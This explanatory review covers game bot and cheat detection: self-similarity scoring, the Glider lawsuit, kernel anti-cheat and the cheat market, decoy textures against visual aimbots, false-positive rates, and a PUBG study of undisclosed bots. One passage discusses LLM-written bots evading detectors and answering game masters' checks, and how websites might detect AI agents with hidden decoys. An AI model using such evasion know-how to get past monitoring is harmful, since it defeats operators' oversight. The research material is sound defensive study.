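Lee and colleagues wanted a measure that would survive game updates and work in more than one game, so they ignored what characters were doing and measured how much it varied. NCSoft's servers log every action as an event of some type, such as killing a monster or trading an item. The method divides a week into five-minute intervals and counts the events of each type in each interval. It then calculates the cosine of the angle between each list of counts and a list of ones, much as Cobot compared two players' verbs. The cosine is 1 when every type of event is equally common and falls as a few types dominate. If σ is the standard deviation of these cosines, self-similarity is

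$$H = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma$$

A character whose mix of actions never changes has a σ of 0 and an H of 1. The table gives invented counts of attacks, items picked up and lines of chat for one bot and one human over twenty minutes.

| Interval | Bot: attacks, items, chat | Cosine | Human: attacks, items, chat | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 10, 0 | 0.700 | 30, 5, 0 | 0.664 |
| 2 | 42, 10, 0 | 0.695 | 0, 0, 12 | 0.577 |
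| 3 | 38, 10, 0 | 0.705 | 10, 10, 10 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 40, 10, 0 | 0.700 | 4, 2, 8 | 0.882 |

For the first interval, the bot's cosine is

$$\frac{40+10+0}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{40^2+10^2+0^2}} = 0.700$$

The standard deviation (σ) of the four cosines is 0.004 for the bot and 0.168 for the human, which gives H = 0.998 and H = 0.916. The gap looks small because H cannot fall below 0.75. Counts cannot be negative, so the cosine stays between 0 and 1 and σ cannot exceed 0.5.

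Forty attacks and ten items give the same cosine as ten attacks and forty items, so a player who switched from one to the other would appear unchanged. A character that stands idle all week also scores close to 1. Lee and colleagues therefore combined H with other features, such as playing time and character level, in a statistical model that estimates the probability that a character is a bot.

Training and testing the model required accounts known to be bots or humans. Game masters made themselves invisible, watched randomly chosen characters and judged each one independently. The study kept only the cases in which all the observers agreed, 650 bots and 549 humans. It reports accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Self-similarity alone gave an AUC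 of 0.90 in Lineage, 0.96 in Aion and 0.83 in Blade & Soul, and the full models gave 0.95, 0.99 and 0.94.

These are good results on much better data than the earlier studies had, though leaving out disputed characters probably made the task easier. The AUC also doesn't measure how many honest players the system would flag at the threshold NCSoft used, and the study doesn't report that number. Oddly, in the full models, a higher H raises the estimated probability of being a bot in Aion but lowers it in the other two games. This can happen when a model contains several overlapping features, so the results for H alone are better evidence that the score itself works.

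NCSoft deployed the system and banned more than 15,000 bot users. The paper gives the start date as February 2013 in one place and February 2015 in another. To reduce mistakes, the company also checked information from outside the game, such as whether an account shared an internet address with known bots or had ever spent much money.

A bot can lower its self-similarity score by varying its actions, but the most profitable routine is usually the most repetitive, and characters with higher self-similarity earned more. Adding a little random activity barely changes the score because the frequent actions dominate it. Playing only a few hours a week evades detection but is unprofitable except on new servers. The method is weakest against people who play normally in the evening and leave a bot running afterwards, since a week of mixed activity can look human. Lee and colleagues accepted this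 weakness because they thought organized groups did more harm.

### Glider and *MDY v. Blizzard*

Michael Donnelly, a programmer, wrote the bot Glider and sold it through his company, MDY Industries. Users gave it a profile listing map points and the levels of monsters to fight. Glider then ran between the points, killed monsters of those levels and picked up the loot. It read monsters' positions from the game's memory, which was easier than recognizing them on the screen. Blizzard's anti-cheat program, Warden, scanned players' computers for known bots, but Glider ran with administrator privileges that helped it avoid the scan.

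MDY sued first, in 2006, after Blizzard demanded that it stop selling Glider. By September 2008, MDY had sold about 120,000 Glider licences for $3.5 million, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Gianvecchio and colleagues report that Blizzard said in the case that bots added over $1 million a year to its operating costs. A district court found for Blizzard on its main claims, and MDY appealed.

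In December 2010, the appeals court ruled partly for each side. Blizzard had argued that players who used bots broke the terms of their licence and so infringed its copyright, which would make MDY liable for helping them. The court agreed that players only licensed their copies of the game and did not own them. But it held that while breaking the ban on bots could be a breach of contract, it was not copyright infringement, because using a bot did not involve copying or any other act reserved to the copyright owner. The court reasoned that otherwise a software company could turn anything it disliked into infringement by forbidding it in the licence.

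MDY lost under a different law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids selling tools that get around technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Glider evaded Warden, which controlled access to the live game world, meaning the changing sights and sounds that a player experiences while connected to the server. The court held that selling Glider was illegal even though its users infringed no copyright. This conflicted with an earlier decision by a federal appeals court in another circuit, which had required some connection to infringement.

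The court sent back for trial the question of whether MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players. It also left open whether fair use, the exception that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, could be a defence to a claim under the Act, because MDY had not raised it. MDY's liability under the Act depended on Warden, so the ruling is much less informative about a bot for a game with no such program, or a bot that never has to evade one.

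### What language models could change

Neither Jagex's review of 2025 nor the Aion 2 notice mentions language models or specifies what kinds of program the banned accounts were running. The operators' figures therefore don't show whether LLM agents already farm in these games.

An LLM is probably a bad choice for playing a farming character directly, because it would likely cost more to run than it earned, and killing the same monster repeatedly requires no reasoning. The four agents that beat Minecraft cost an estimated $4.80 each per hour, while the best bots in the Lineage data earned about 21 cents an hour. These figures come from different games and years, and models keep getting cheaper, but the gap is more than twentyfold.

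Using an LLM to write the bot makes more sense, because the owner pays once and can run the script on any number of accounts. It should also make some kinds of evasion easier, since imitating human mouse movements is mostly a programming problem, and so is producing hundreds of different routes, which Mitterhofer and colleagues expected players to have to record themselves. Long pauses and varied activity still reduce a bot's income, however its code was written. Detectors that force bots to slow down or vary their work, such as those that measure self-similarity, should therefore remain more effective than those that depend on the bot maker's lack of time or skill.

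Of the detection methods, a game master's conversation with a suspected bot is probably the most vulnerable to LLMs. It worked because, as Chen and colleagues put it, "a bot cannot speak like a human". A scripted bot could now use an LLM to reply like one, and this would cost very little because the bot would need to call the LLM only when somebody spoke to it.

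## Aimbots and anti-cheat software in shooting games

An aimbot takes over only the aiming, whereas a farming bot plays in its owner's place. The cheater still decides where to go and when to fight, so most of what reaches the server is ordinary human play. Operators of shooting games therefore rely heavily on software that inspects the player's computer. This software has made cheating more expensive but has not stopped it, and some players object to how much it can access.

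### Why the cheater starts ahead

A client has to draw an opponent as soon as the opponent comes round a corner, so the server usually sends it the opponent's position slightly in advance. That position is then in the memory of the player's own machine. A *wallhack* reads it and shows opponents through walls, and a conventional aimbot reads it to work out where to point the weapon. Encryption doesn't solve the problem, because the client has to decrypt the positions to use them.

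Antivirus software works with the cooperation of the computer's owner, but anti-cheat software has to work against an owner who buys the cheat, installs it and helps it run. Security researchers call this a man-at-the-end attack.

A well-designed server can reduce the damage from cheating. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (Alangari and Alharbi, 2025) describes servers that recalculate the result of every action and send each client only what it needs to draw. These measures prevent a cheater from falsely reporting a win and limit what a wallhack can show. They do little against an aimbot, which sends the server only legal mouse movements. The extra checking can add delays that players notice in a fast game.

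### User level, kernel and server

Windows runs ordinary programs in *user mode*, where each program has its own memory and needs permission to read another's. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, and the device drivers that run inside it don't have these limits. Anti-cheat software can run at either level.

Anti-cheat software that runs in user mode checks that nobody has altered the game's files, looks for known cheating tools and tries to stop other programs from examining the game as it runs. Valve Anti-Cheat, which protects Counter-Strike 2, works this way. A cheat with the same privileges can often hide from this software, and a cheat running in the kernel can hide even more easily.

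Windows normally loads only drivers with an approved signature, which anti-cheat companies can obtain and cheat makers can't. This should give kernel-level anti-cheat the advantage, but cheats also get into the kernel by exploiting security flaws in signed drivers from legitimate companies. Anti-cheat programs respond by blocking the drivers known to be faulty and searching the kernel for code that doesn't belong there. A cheat that loads before the anti-cheat may have already covered its tracks, so Vanguard, the anti-cheat that Riot Games built for Valorant, started with the computer and ran whether or not anyone was playing.

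Operators analyse records of play on the server, much as they do to find farming bots. Cheaters can't tamper with these records, and the analysis doesn't require access to players' computers. However, the analysis usually happens after a cheater has already spoiled the match, and operators have to infer cheating from results that a very good player might also produce.

### The market for cheats

In *Anti-Cheat*, Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024) at the University of Birmingham measured how well these defences work by what people pay to get past them. They collected data on 80 websites that sold cheats, mostly hosted in Europe and North America. The sites were professionally run, with monthly subscriptions, customer reviews, card payments and status pages showing which cheats currently worked. Almost every product combined an aimbot with a wallhack, and prices ran from about $10 to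 $240 a month.

No seller publishes financial accounts, so the researchers estimated revenue by multiplying each site's monthly visits by its average price and by the share of visitors who buy. For that share they used 0.7% to 4%, a range from ordinary online retail. The site Ring-1, for example, had 115,353 visits a month and an average price of $54, which gives between $44,000 and $249,000 a month. The estimated total for all 80 sites is between $12.8 million and $73.2 million a year, with between 30,000 and 174,000 customers a month.

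The upper figure is almost six times the lower one. The whole gap comes from the retail conversion rate, which may not suit a grey market. The available checks suggest the true figure is near the top of the range or above it. Payment records from a lawsuit showed that one site, Veteran Cheats, sold 5,848 cheats for the game Destiny 2 in 19 months, while the model's highest estimate was 3,699. Another site, Cheat Army, had 1,188 active customers in its chat group. The researchers compared this count with their range for a different, busier site. Cheat Army's own traffic would give a range of about 220 to 1,240, which puts the count near the top.

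The team also tested the anti-cheat in 11 popular shooting games. They wrote 14 small attacks, such as altering a game file or inserting code into the running game, and recorded whether the anti-cheat blocked the attack, crashed the game, banned the account or did nothing. They then ranked the games and tracked how often the cheats on nine sites were working over 37 days.

| Strength of defence | Game | Anti-cheat runs in | Average time cheats worked |
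|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 50% |
| 2 | Fortnite | Kernel | 70% |
| 3 | Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 88% |
| 4 | Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83% |
| 5 | The Finals | Kernel | 83% |
| 6 | Overwatch 2 | User mode | 74% |
| 7 | Apex Legends | Kernel | 77% |
| 8 | Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 72% |
| 9= | Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86% |
| 9= | Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 100% (one cheat) |
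| 11 | Battlefield 1 | User mode | 98% (three cheats) |

Across eleven games, the average price of cheats rose with the strength of the game's anti-cheat defences (a correlation of 0.948) but had almost no relationship with the number of players (−0.101). The sample is small, and the games are not fully independent, since Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2 share one anti-cheat system and Apex Legends and The Finals share another. Even so, a correlation as high as 0.948 is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear that strong defences cause the high prices. Players of very competitive games may be willing to pay more for cheats, and the number of players doesn't measure that willingness.

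The ranking covers only part of each game's protection. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not buy and run cheats, so a system that mainly recognises known cheats would score badly. They also left out server-side behavioural analysis, which Battlefield 1 mostly relies on.

In 2025 three of the researchers, Collins, Muench and Chothia, presented *Watching the Watchers* at the Black Hat security conference. They said that they had monitored the 80 sites for six months, that about 174,000 people were using cheats from them at any time, and that the top sites made about $5 million a year. The traffic figures on their slides are from 2023, though, and 174,000 was the upper end of the earlier estimate. The new material is mostly about defences. Some games now give each player a slightly different build of the program, so that a cheat made for one copy fails on another. Vanguard hides important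 data from everything except approved parts of the game. Anti-cheat programs also look for add-on hardware that reads the computer's memory directly, and several of them block faulty drivers that criminals have used in ransomware and other attacks.

Lawsuits against cheat sellers have had mixed results. Bungie, which makes Destiny 2, won $6.7 million from Lavi Cheats and also sued several other sellers. All of these sellers were still in business in 2024, but only one still offered a Destiny 2 cheat. The lawsuits therefore seem to have protected Bungie's game more than they hurt the cheat trade. Collins and colleagues found no successful case against a cheat seller under laws on circumventing technical protections, although Blizzard's case against the maker of Glider comes close.

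### Aimbots that see only the screen

A visual aimbot uses an image-recognition model to find opponents on the screen, then moves the aim towards them, without reading the game's memory. It can run on a second computer, out of reach of any anti-cheat software on the first. Shaikh, Ni and Dacier (2026) acknowledge in *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* that anti-cheat software might block screen capture on the player's own machine, so they overstate slightly when they call visual aimbots completely undetectable by commercial kernel-level anti-cheat.

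A visual aimbot can't detect opponents behind walls, which makes it less powerful than a cheat that reads memory. This limit also makes the cheater harder to identify, because their aim won't follow an opponent who is out of sight. Some visual aimbots also imitate the small irregularities of human hand movements.

One response is to study how players aim. *XGuardian* (Zhang, Sun and Qian, 2026) detects aim-assisting cheats in general, using only the two angles that describe where a player is looking. It calculates the speed, acceleration and changes of direction of the aim in a short stretch of the match's replay file around each kill. A neural network then checks whether the movement looks like cheating, and a second method marks the moments that most affected the result, so that a human reviewer doesn't have to watch hours of play. On real Counter-Strike 2 matches involving 5,486 players,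 XGuardian found up to 90.7% of the cheating, with a false-positive rate of 4.1%.

In *AntiCheatPT*, Loo, Lužkov and Burelli (2025) also worked from replays of real matches. They collected 795 Counter-Strike 2 matches and trained a model to detect cheating from the four seconds around each kill. Its accuracy was 89.17%, but calling every kill honest would have scored 82% on the same test. The model identified 63% of cheaters' kills and wrongly flagged 3.2% of honest ones. If such errors were independent, an honest player with 15 kills in a match would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, so Loo and colleagues recommend judging several kills together.

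Their work also shows that the usual labels are poor. In a check of 50 matches where Valve had banned at least one player, they found that its bans covered only 24.7% of the cheaters. A detector trained on bans alone would learn to treat many cheaters as honest. The team therefore reviewed all 317 matches with a banned player by hand, but not the other 478.

### Decoys and camouflage

Visual aimbots react to anything their image model detects as a person, and these models make mistakes that people don't. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AIMTRAP, a system that exploits those mistakes. It adds decoy textures to walls, which the aimbot mistakes for opponents but people see as slightly odd brick or plaster, and camouflage textures to players' characters, which make the aimbot less likely to detect them. If a player's aim keeps locking onto blank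 walls, the operator has evidence of cheating that is easy to check.

It is hard to make a texture that fools the model from different distances and angles and in different light. Wang and colleagues adjust each texture until it works on average across many computer-rendered views. Shaikh and colleagues had earlier tried textures in the game world, but the results were inconsistent, so they used small patches drawn directly on the screen instead. When the researchers knew which image model the aimbot used, patches of most sizes caught it over 90% of the time. Larger patches caught other models 60% to 90% of the time. They did most of this work in their own game and then tried the patches in Fortnite.

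AIMTRAP's main results come from rendered images, not from play. The decoy was the aimbot's first choice of target in 96.9% of 122,880 views, but the decoys' success rate fell to 59% when the aimbot used the largest image model in the tests. The camouflage hid the character in 85.1% of 51,200 views, but it worked in only 39% of the longer-distance views at the widest angle to one side.

Wang and colleagues also ran 40 matches of Counter-Strike 2 on a small map they had built, with 16 decoys. Twenty paid players each played one match honestly and one with an aimbot, without knowing the purpose of the study. AIMTRAP classified all 40 correctly. XGuardian detected only three of the 20 cheating matches, despite its good results on real matches. It had probably learned patterns specific to other cheats, and the unusual map probably made detection harder.

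The test used real players in a real game, but the researchers chose the map, the aimbot and its settings, and cheat makers had not yet had a chance to adapt. To make adapting difficult, AIMTRAP changes its textures from match to match and deletes them afterwards. It relies on conventional anti-cheat to stop cheaters from copying the textures before then, so it would supplement the kernel driver, not replace it.

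### How many flagged players are honest

The share of bans that are mistakes depends on how common cheating is. If $c$ is the share of players who cheat, $d$ the share of cheaters whom the detector catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then the share of flagged players who are honest is

$$\frac{f(1-c)}{f(1-c)+dc}$$

Suppose that 1% of 100,000 players cheat, and that a detector flags 95% of cheaters and 1% of honest players. It flags 950 of the 1,000 cheaters and 990 of the 99,000 honest players, so 51% of the players it flags are honest.

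AIMTRAP flags a player after three suspicious encounters with decoys in a match. Wang and colleagues report a far lower false-positive rate for it, 0.00184% in simulation. At that rate, it would flag about two honest players along with the 950 cheaters.

However, this figure is a calculation that rests on the doubtful assumption that an honest player meets exactly three decoys. In tests on recorded movements, the system misjudged 2.64% of honest encounters with a decoy, so the chance of a false alarm on all three is 0.0264 cubed, or 0.0000184. Honest players in the staged matches averaged 15 encounters, and the binomial formula in the same paper gives them about a 0.66% chance of at least three false alarms.

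| Assumed false-positive rate | Honest players flagged | Cheaters flagged | Share of flagged who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 950 | 51% |
| 0.00184% (AIMTRAP as reported) | 2 | 950 | 0.2% |
| 0.66% (AIMTRAP with 15 encounters) | 654 | 950 | 41% |

Wang and colleagues report an even lower rate for real matches, 3.49 in 100 million, but it has the same problem. They calculated it by cubing the error rate of 1 in 306 that they saw in honest encounters. The direct evidence is that AIMTRAP flagged none of 20 honest players, which shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 14%.

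The system may still be good, because the operator can require more evidence before flagging a player. If the threshold were five suspicious encounters, the false-positive rate over 15 encounters would drop to about 0.003%, and every cheater in the staged matches would still have been flagged. This assumes the errors are independent, but a player who likes to watch one doorway might trigger the same decoy repeatedly.

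Nobody knows what share of players cheat. The five games that Collins and colleagues featured in 2025 together had about 178 million monthly players, so 174,000 cheat customers would be about 0.1% of them, though people also get cheats elsewhere and for other games. Loo and colleagues found that about 2.8% of players were cheating in a sample of 50 matches without any bans. With the detector from the first example, 91% of flagged players would be honest if 0.1% of players cheat, and 27% would be if 2.8% do.

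A detector's overall accuracy doesn't show how often it accuses innocent players. In *Server-side Anti-cheat in FPS games for Aimbot detection*, Dhinge, Sukum and colleagues (2026) compared two detectors for an earlier version of Counter-Strike. The simpler one had an accuracy of 96.2% and a false-positive rate of 2.68%, while the other had an accuracy of 88.6% and a false-positive rate of 0.97%. The researchers preferred the less accurate detector because it would accuse fewer innocent players.

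False positives accumulate when players are tested in every match. At a false-positive rate of 0.66% per match, nearly half of all honest players would be flagged at least once in 100 matches. An operator that bans automatically therefore needs a very low rate or several independent signs of cheating. An operator can tolerate a much higher rate if the detector only chooses which replays a person should watch, as XGuardian can.

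### The privacy dispute

Kernel-level anti-cheat can read almost anything on the computer, and a fault in it can crash the whole machine. In *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, Dorner and Klausner (2024) compared four such systems with rootkits, malware that hides deep in a computer and gives an intruder control of it. They gave each system one point for each of seven properties it had, including starting before or with the operating system, sending data out and being hard to remove. Vanguard and FACEIT, the anti-cheat of a competitive gaming platform, scored at least four points, the threshold for counting as rootkit-like. BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat scored lower.

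The researchers chose the threshold of four themselves, and the score leaves out the most obvious difference, which is that players agree to install anti-cheat and its makers are known companies. The score shows what the software could do if someone misused it, not that anyone has. But agreement counts for less if players don't know what they are agreeing to. Alangari and Alharbi cite a legal analysis which argues that EU privacy law generally requires informed consent for scanning beyond the game itself. The same analysis found that most games' policies described anti-cheat only vaguely and did not mention that it ran in the kernel.

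Anti-cheat software can also make a computer less secure and less stable. According to Collins and colleagues, Vanguard disables part of Windows' protection against kernel tampering to set a trap for cheats. In September 2026, TweakTown's *Windows preview update KB51224010 is reportedly crashing Battlefield 6* (2026) described crashes in several games with anti-cheat after a Windows update, though such reports don't establish which program was at fault.

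Operators can reply that people who play fairly would be worse off without kernel-level anti-cheat. The two strongest defences in the Birmingham tests both ran in the kernel, and the stronger of the two was the only one tested that started with the computer. Collins and colleagues concluded that a computer is never as safe as when its owner is playing Fortnite or Valorant, because the anti-cheat keeps out much more than cheats.

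The same tests show that kernel access alone achieves little. Warzone's anti-cheat ran in the kernel and detected none of the kernel-level attacks. Overwatch 2's ran in user mode and did better, partly because the game banned people for minor offences and required a new phone number for each account. Visual aimbots weaken the operators' case further because they can run on a second computer, which a driver on the player's computer can't inspect. The software is then just as intrusive but can prevent a smaller share of cheating. Kernel-level anti-cheat seems easiest to justify in games with serious competition, when the operator explains clearly what the software does and runs it only during play.

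Riot has moved in that direction. Windows Forum's *Windows 11 Anti-Cheat Compared* (2026) reported in October that on Windows 11 computers that pass six security checks, Vanguard can now load on demand instead of running all the time. Other kinds of security software are going further. Cimpanu's *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (2026) reported in November that some had begun to leave the kernel altogether.

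### A higher price, and what it means for agents elsewhere

Cheats were on sale for every game in the Birmingham study. Cheats for Valorant worked only half the time on average, but at least one worked throughout the 37 days, so a determined buyer could have cheated without a break. Tom Chothia, one of the researchers, said in the University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* that "cheaters have to pay a lot more to cheat at games with stronger defenses."

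A higher price probably means fewer cheaters, but the study did not count the cheaters in each game. The effect should be largest among people who cheat for fun and pay for it themselves. Someone who runs agents for profit, for example to post fake reviews or buy up concert tickets, will pay as long as the income exceeds the cost. One evasion tool can also serve thousands of accounts, as with farming bots, so a defence has to make each account or action more expensive, for example by requiring a phone number.

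Websites that want to detect AI agents face the same basic problem as game operators. An agent that looks at the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard, as SIMA 2 does in games, sends a website much the same signals as a person. Detection is also harder for websites, because few people would install a kernel driver to visit one, and a handful of clicks provides far less evidence than a match that the server records 64 times a second.

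The base-rate calculation applies in every setting, but its result depends on how common agents are. If 30% of a site's visitors were agents, the detector that catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1% would be wrong about only 2.4% of the visitors it flagged. Even a correct flag would be weaker evidence of wrongdoing than in a shooting game, where using an aimbot is always against the rules. An agent on a shopping site may be buying groceries for someone who asked it to.

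Decoys are probably the easiest of these defences for websites to copy. A page can include text or buttons that people don't see but an agent reading the page's code does. AIMTRAP's results suggest that such traps work best when the defender knows which model to expect, and website operators usually don't. Decoys would also mistake blind people for agents more often than other users, because screen readers may pick up the same hidden text.

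## Weak bots among human opponents in PUBG

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a shooting game in which dozens of players share one map and try to stay alive the longest. In 2020 its operator, PUBG Corporation, began adding bots to ordinary matches alongside the human opponents. Unlike aimbots and farming bots, these bots broke no rules, and the operator expected them to lose.

### What changed in 2020

By 2020, PUBG was three years old and its veterans had become very hard to beat. A project manager quoted in The Quint's *PUBG Adds Bots to Bridge Gap Between Pro and New Users* wrote that many newer players were "being eliminated early with no kills", often without doing any damage. The mobile version had included bots since 2018. The console versions got them in spring 2020, and the PC version followed on 20 May with Update 7.2.

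The bots followed rules for moving, shooting and collecting equipment. According to The Loadout, they could move around the terrain without walking off cliffs, adjusted their aim for bullet drop, and picked up the equipment people usually carry at each stage of a match. They were still weak opponents, and Destructoid's *PUBG is testing Ranked mode on PC and bots aren't invited* reported that they could not yet lean, jump or throw anything.

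TheSixthAxis' *PUBG update 7.2 released on test servers and adds Ranked mode* (2020) explained that the number of bots in a match depended on the players' skill and on how many people were on the server. Better players were supposed to meet fewer bots. This went wrong on consoles at first, and DBLTAP's *PUBG Corp Responds to Feedback About Bot-filled Matchmaking in Console Games* reported that some people complained of matches that were 80% bots. Ranked mode, which reached PC in update 7.2, had no bots. Bots never joined human squads, unlike Ally, the talking teammate that PUBG's operator developed later.

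PUBG Corporation announced all this publicly, but the game did not mark the bots during a match. Players could identify them only afterwards, in the match records. The University of Florida's *Video game AI opponents boost play time, gaming with friends* states that there was no way to tell people and bots apart. That can be true only during play, and it is doubtful even then for May 2020, when an opponent that jumped had to be human.

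### How the study compared players

The main evidence on how players responded comes from *Interlopers or Catalysts?* (2026), by Zhechao Yang of George Mason University with Qili Wang and Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida. They followed 3,798 players of the PC version from 2 December 2019 to 3 August 2020. They cite PUBG's data service for developers and snowball sampling, in which each sampled player leads to others, so the sample was probably not random.

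One group consisted of players who, after their first match with bots, played only in matches that contained them. The comparison group played only in matches without bots after the update. The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the first group's play with the change in the second group's over the same weeks. In simplified notation, the model is

$$\log y_{it} = \beta B_{it} + \gamma X_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

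Here $y_{it}$ is how much player $i$ played in week $t$, and $B_{it}$ switches from 0 to 1 when that player first meets bots. The term $\alpha_i$ accounts for lasting differences between players, and $\delta_t$ accounts for anything that affects everyone in the same week. $X_{it}$ covers other measured factors, such as the difficulty of the player's matches, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained variation. The coefficient $\beta$ is the estimated effect of the bots.

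### What the percentages mean

In April 2026, George Mason University's *Fake it until they make it* reported the working paper's results. Players who met bots played 16.7% more games and spent 49.3% more time playing. They also played 8.8% more games with friends and spent 27.7% more time playing with them. The published abstract gives no percentages, but the online appendices to *Interlopers or Catalysts?* contain almost identical estimates, so the results barely changed before publication. The University of Florida's figures of about 50% and 28% are the same results rounded, and its 28% increase in "team play" refers to time with friends.

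| Weekly outcome | Working paper | Appendix: players who started before March 2020 | Appendix: controlling for COVID-19 cases | Appendix: effect in plain units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 16.7% | 0.168 | 0.079 | 0.253 games |
| Playing time | 49.3% | 0.496 | 0.284 | 2.54 minutes |
| Games with friends | 8.8% | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.130 games |
| Time with friends | 27.7% | 0.279 | 0.163 | 1.45 minutes |

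The working paper appears to calculate its percentages by multiplying $\beta$ by 100, which is unreliable here. Zero has no logarithm, so researchers usually add 1 to every value first, and the result then depends on the unit. If a player goes from no play in a week to 12 minutes, the logarithm rises by 2.56 with time in minutes but by only 0.18 with time in hours. This matters because only about 37% of the weeks in the data seem to have included a match.

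Yang and colleagues also report two estimates that avoid the problem. A Poisson model, which can handle zeros, gives 78.1% more games and 82.9% more games with friends. A model using raw games and minutes gives about one extra game per player every four weeks and 2.54 extra minutes a week. The percentages are large despite the tiny absolute effect because players who later met bots had averaged only about three minutes of recorded play a week. Either they rarely played or the data missed many of their matches. Taken at face value, the extra play totals less than half an hour per player between the update and early August.

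### Who met the bots

PUBG Corporation did not assign bots at random. A player's skill affected how many bots they met, and anyone could avoid bots by playing Ranked. Some players also sought them out, including one who told the researchers about liking "jumping into AI matches" after a losing streak.

Yang and colleagues tested whether players' earlier records predicted who would meet bots and when. Of 104 coefficients, one was statistically significant, when about five would be expected by chance alone. This suggests that meeting bots was unrelated to the traits they measured, such as past playing time and kill distance, though it could still be related to something they could not measure, such as a sudden increase in free time.

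A more basic problem is that people have to play to meet a bot. Suppose someone plays in one week out of four, whatever the opponents are like. Over the ten weeks starting with the week of their first bot match, they will play in 32.5% of weeks on average, because they always play in the first week. This looks like a 30% increase over their usual 25%, even though the bots had no effect.

In the week-by-week estimates in the appendices, the share of play that was with friends jumped by 0.335 in the week of the first bot match, then stayed 0.08 to 0.11 above its earlier level for eight weeks. The first-week artefact can't explain why the share stayed higher. But people who come back to a game often play for several weeks, and that could produce a lasting rise even if the bots had no effect.

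Ranked mode arrived on the same day, which makes the comparison even harder. The comparison group needed matches without bots, so many of these players were probably in Ranked. The study may therefore have compared a relaxed mode with a new, more demanding one. One interviewee was wary of taking friends into matches without bots because performance there "really matters for the team's rank", which is a complaint about Ranked and has little to do with bots.

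Another result in the appendices fits this explanation. Players who met bots and later moved to human-only matches still played more than players who had never met bots, but the estimate for time with friends was only 0.032, about a ninth of the main result.

Yang and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be to undo their findings. A factor that multiplied a player's odds of meeting bots by 1.8 could be enough to undo the finding on playing time, and having more free time might well have that effect.

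### The pandemic

The bots reached PC in the middle of the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The term $\delta_t$ removes any effect that the pandemic had on all players equally. The estimate could still be biased if the pandemic affected the two groups differently, for example by giving casual players more extra time than committed ones.

Neither of the study's two checks addresses this. The first excluded players whose first recorded match came after 1 March 2020, only about 1% of the sample, and showed that newcomers did not drive the result. The second added weekly confirmed US cases, and the estimates fell by 42% to 53%. This large drop is hard to interpret because the researchers didn't know which players lived in the United States, and because they had to remove $\delta_t$ to include case counts, which are the same for every player in a given week.

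### Wins as signs of skill

Yang and colleagues attribute the extra play to *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can succeed. Players who can't tell whether an opponent they beat was a bot may take the win as a sign of their own skill. They then want to play more, and they feel useful enough in a squad to invite friends. Yang told George Mason University that an obviously artificial opponent could "make the achievement feel less valuable".

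To test this, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They had no measure of players' beliefs, so they used the average distance from which a player killed opponents as a proxy for self-efficacy, and assists (damaging an opponent whom a teammate then kills) as a proxy for responsibility towards the team.

The estimates for the probability of quitting illustrate the method. Meeting bots raised kill distance by 0.324, and each unit increase in kill distance lowered the probability of quitting by 0.268 (all on logarithmic scales). Multiplying the two gives a reduction of 0.087 through kill distance. The same calculation gives 0.017 through assists, and the remaining 0.119 passes through neither. The two stand-ins therefore carry a little under half of the total effect.

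Kill distance is weak evidence about confidence, because clumsy opponents are easier to hit from far away and the distance can rise without players becoming more confident. The analysis also includes weeks when people did not play and so had no kills to measure. If the researchers entered zeros for those weeks, not playing would count as low confidence, and part of the link between low confidence and quitting would come from those zeros.

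The researchers also interviewed ten players who had played at least ten matches of each kind. Several described the matches with bots as relaxing or good for their confidence, and some said they usually couldn't identify the bots during play. All ten said they would be more inclined to keep playing after several matches with kills than after several with none. Players would probably say the same if the bots were openly labelled. One player who reported gaining confidence also called the wins "easy kills", so at least that player did not think they were impressive.

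An earlier abstract of *Interlopers or Catalysts?* stated that the results "reveal" that beating bots can significantly boost players' confidence. The published abstract is more cautious, saying only that the design "can allow" players to interpret success as a sign of competence.

A simpler explanation is that the bots made matches easier, which doesn't require players to mistake them for humans. *Personalized games* reports that in a randomised trial in a mobile game, lower difficulty alone increased engagement, retention and spending. The results by skill level also fit this explanation. When Yang and colleagues split the players by their earlier kills per match, the estimate for playing time was 0.55 for the weaker half and 0.42 for the stronger half. They attribute the stronger half's result to beginners who stay and become better opponents for everyone. Eleven weeks seems short for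 that, and good players may simply enjoy easy wins.

### What a label changes

Every player in the PUBG study received the same general announcement, so the study can't show what effect labels would have had. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) tested labels directly in an auction. Two players bid against each other for a prize of 100 points. Both pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Someone who has bid 95 against 100 loses 95 by stopping, but only 5 by going to 105 and winning, so the bidding can easily pass the value of the prize.

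The experiment separately varied what its 1,395 participants read about their opponent and whom they faced. Every statement they read was true. With the actual opponent held constant, mentioning a human as a certain or possible opponent raised the median price by 6.7 points, while mentioning an AI "trained to play optimally" lowered it by 8.8 points. Neither the plain label "an AI" nor "an AI trained to imitate humans" had a detectable effect.

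If this carries over to PUBG, just calling an opponent a "bot" might have little effect on players, while calling it "a bot that is weaker than you" might have a large one. However, nobody tested that description, and the experiment measured bidding rather than confidence or enjoyment. It also used each description in separate sessions, so other differences between sessions could have affected the results.

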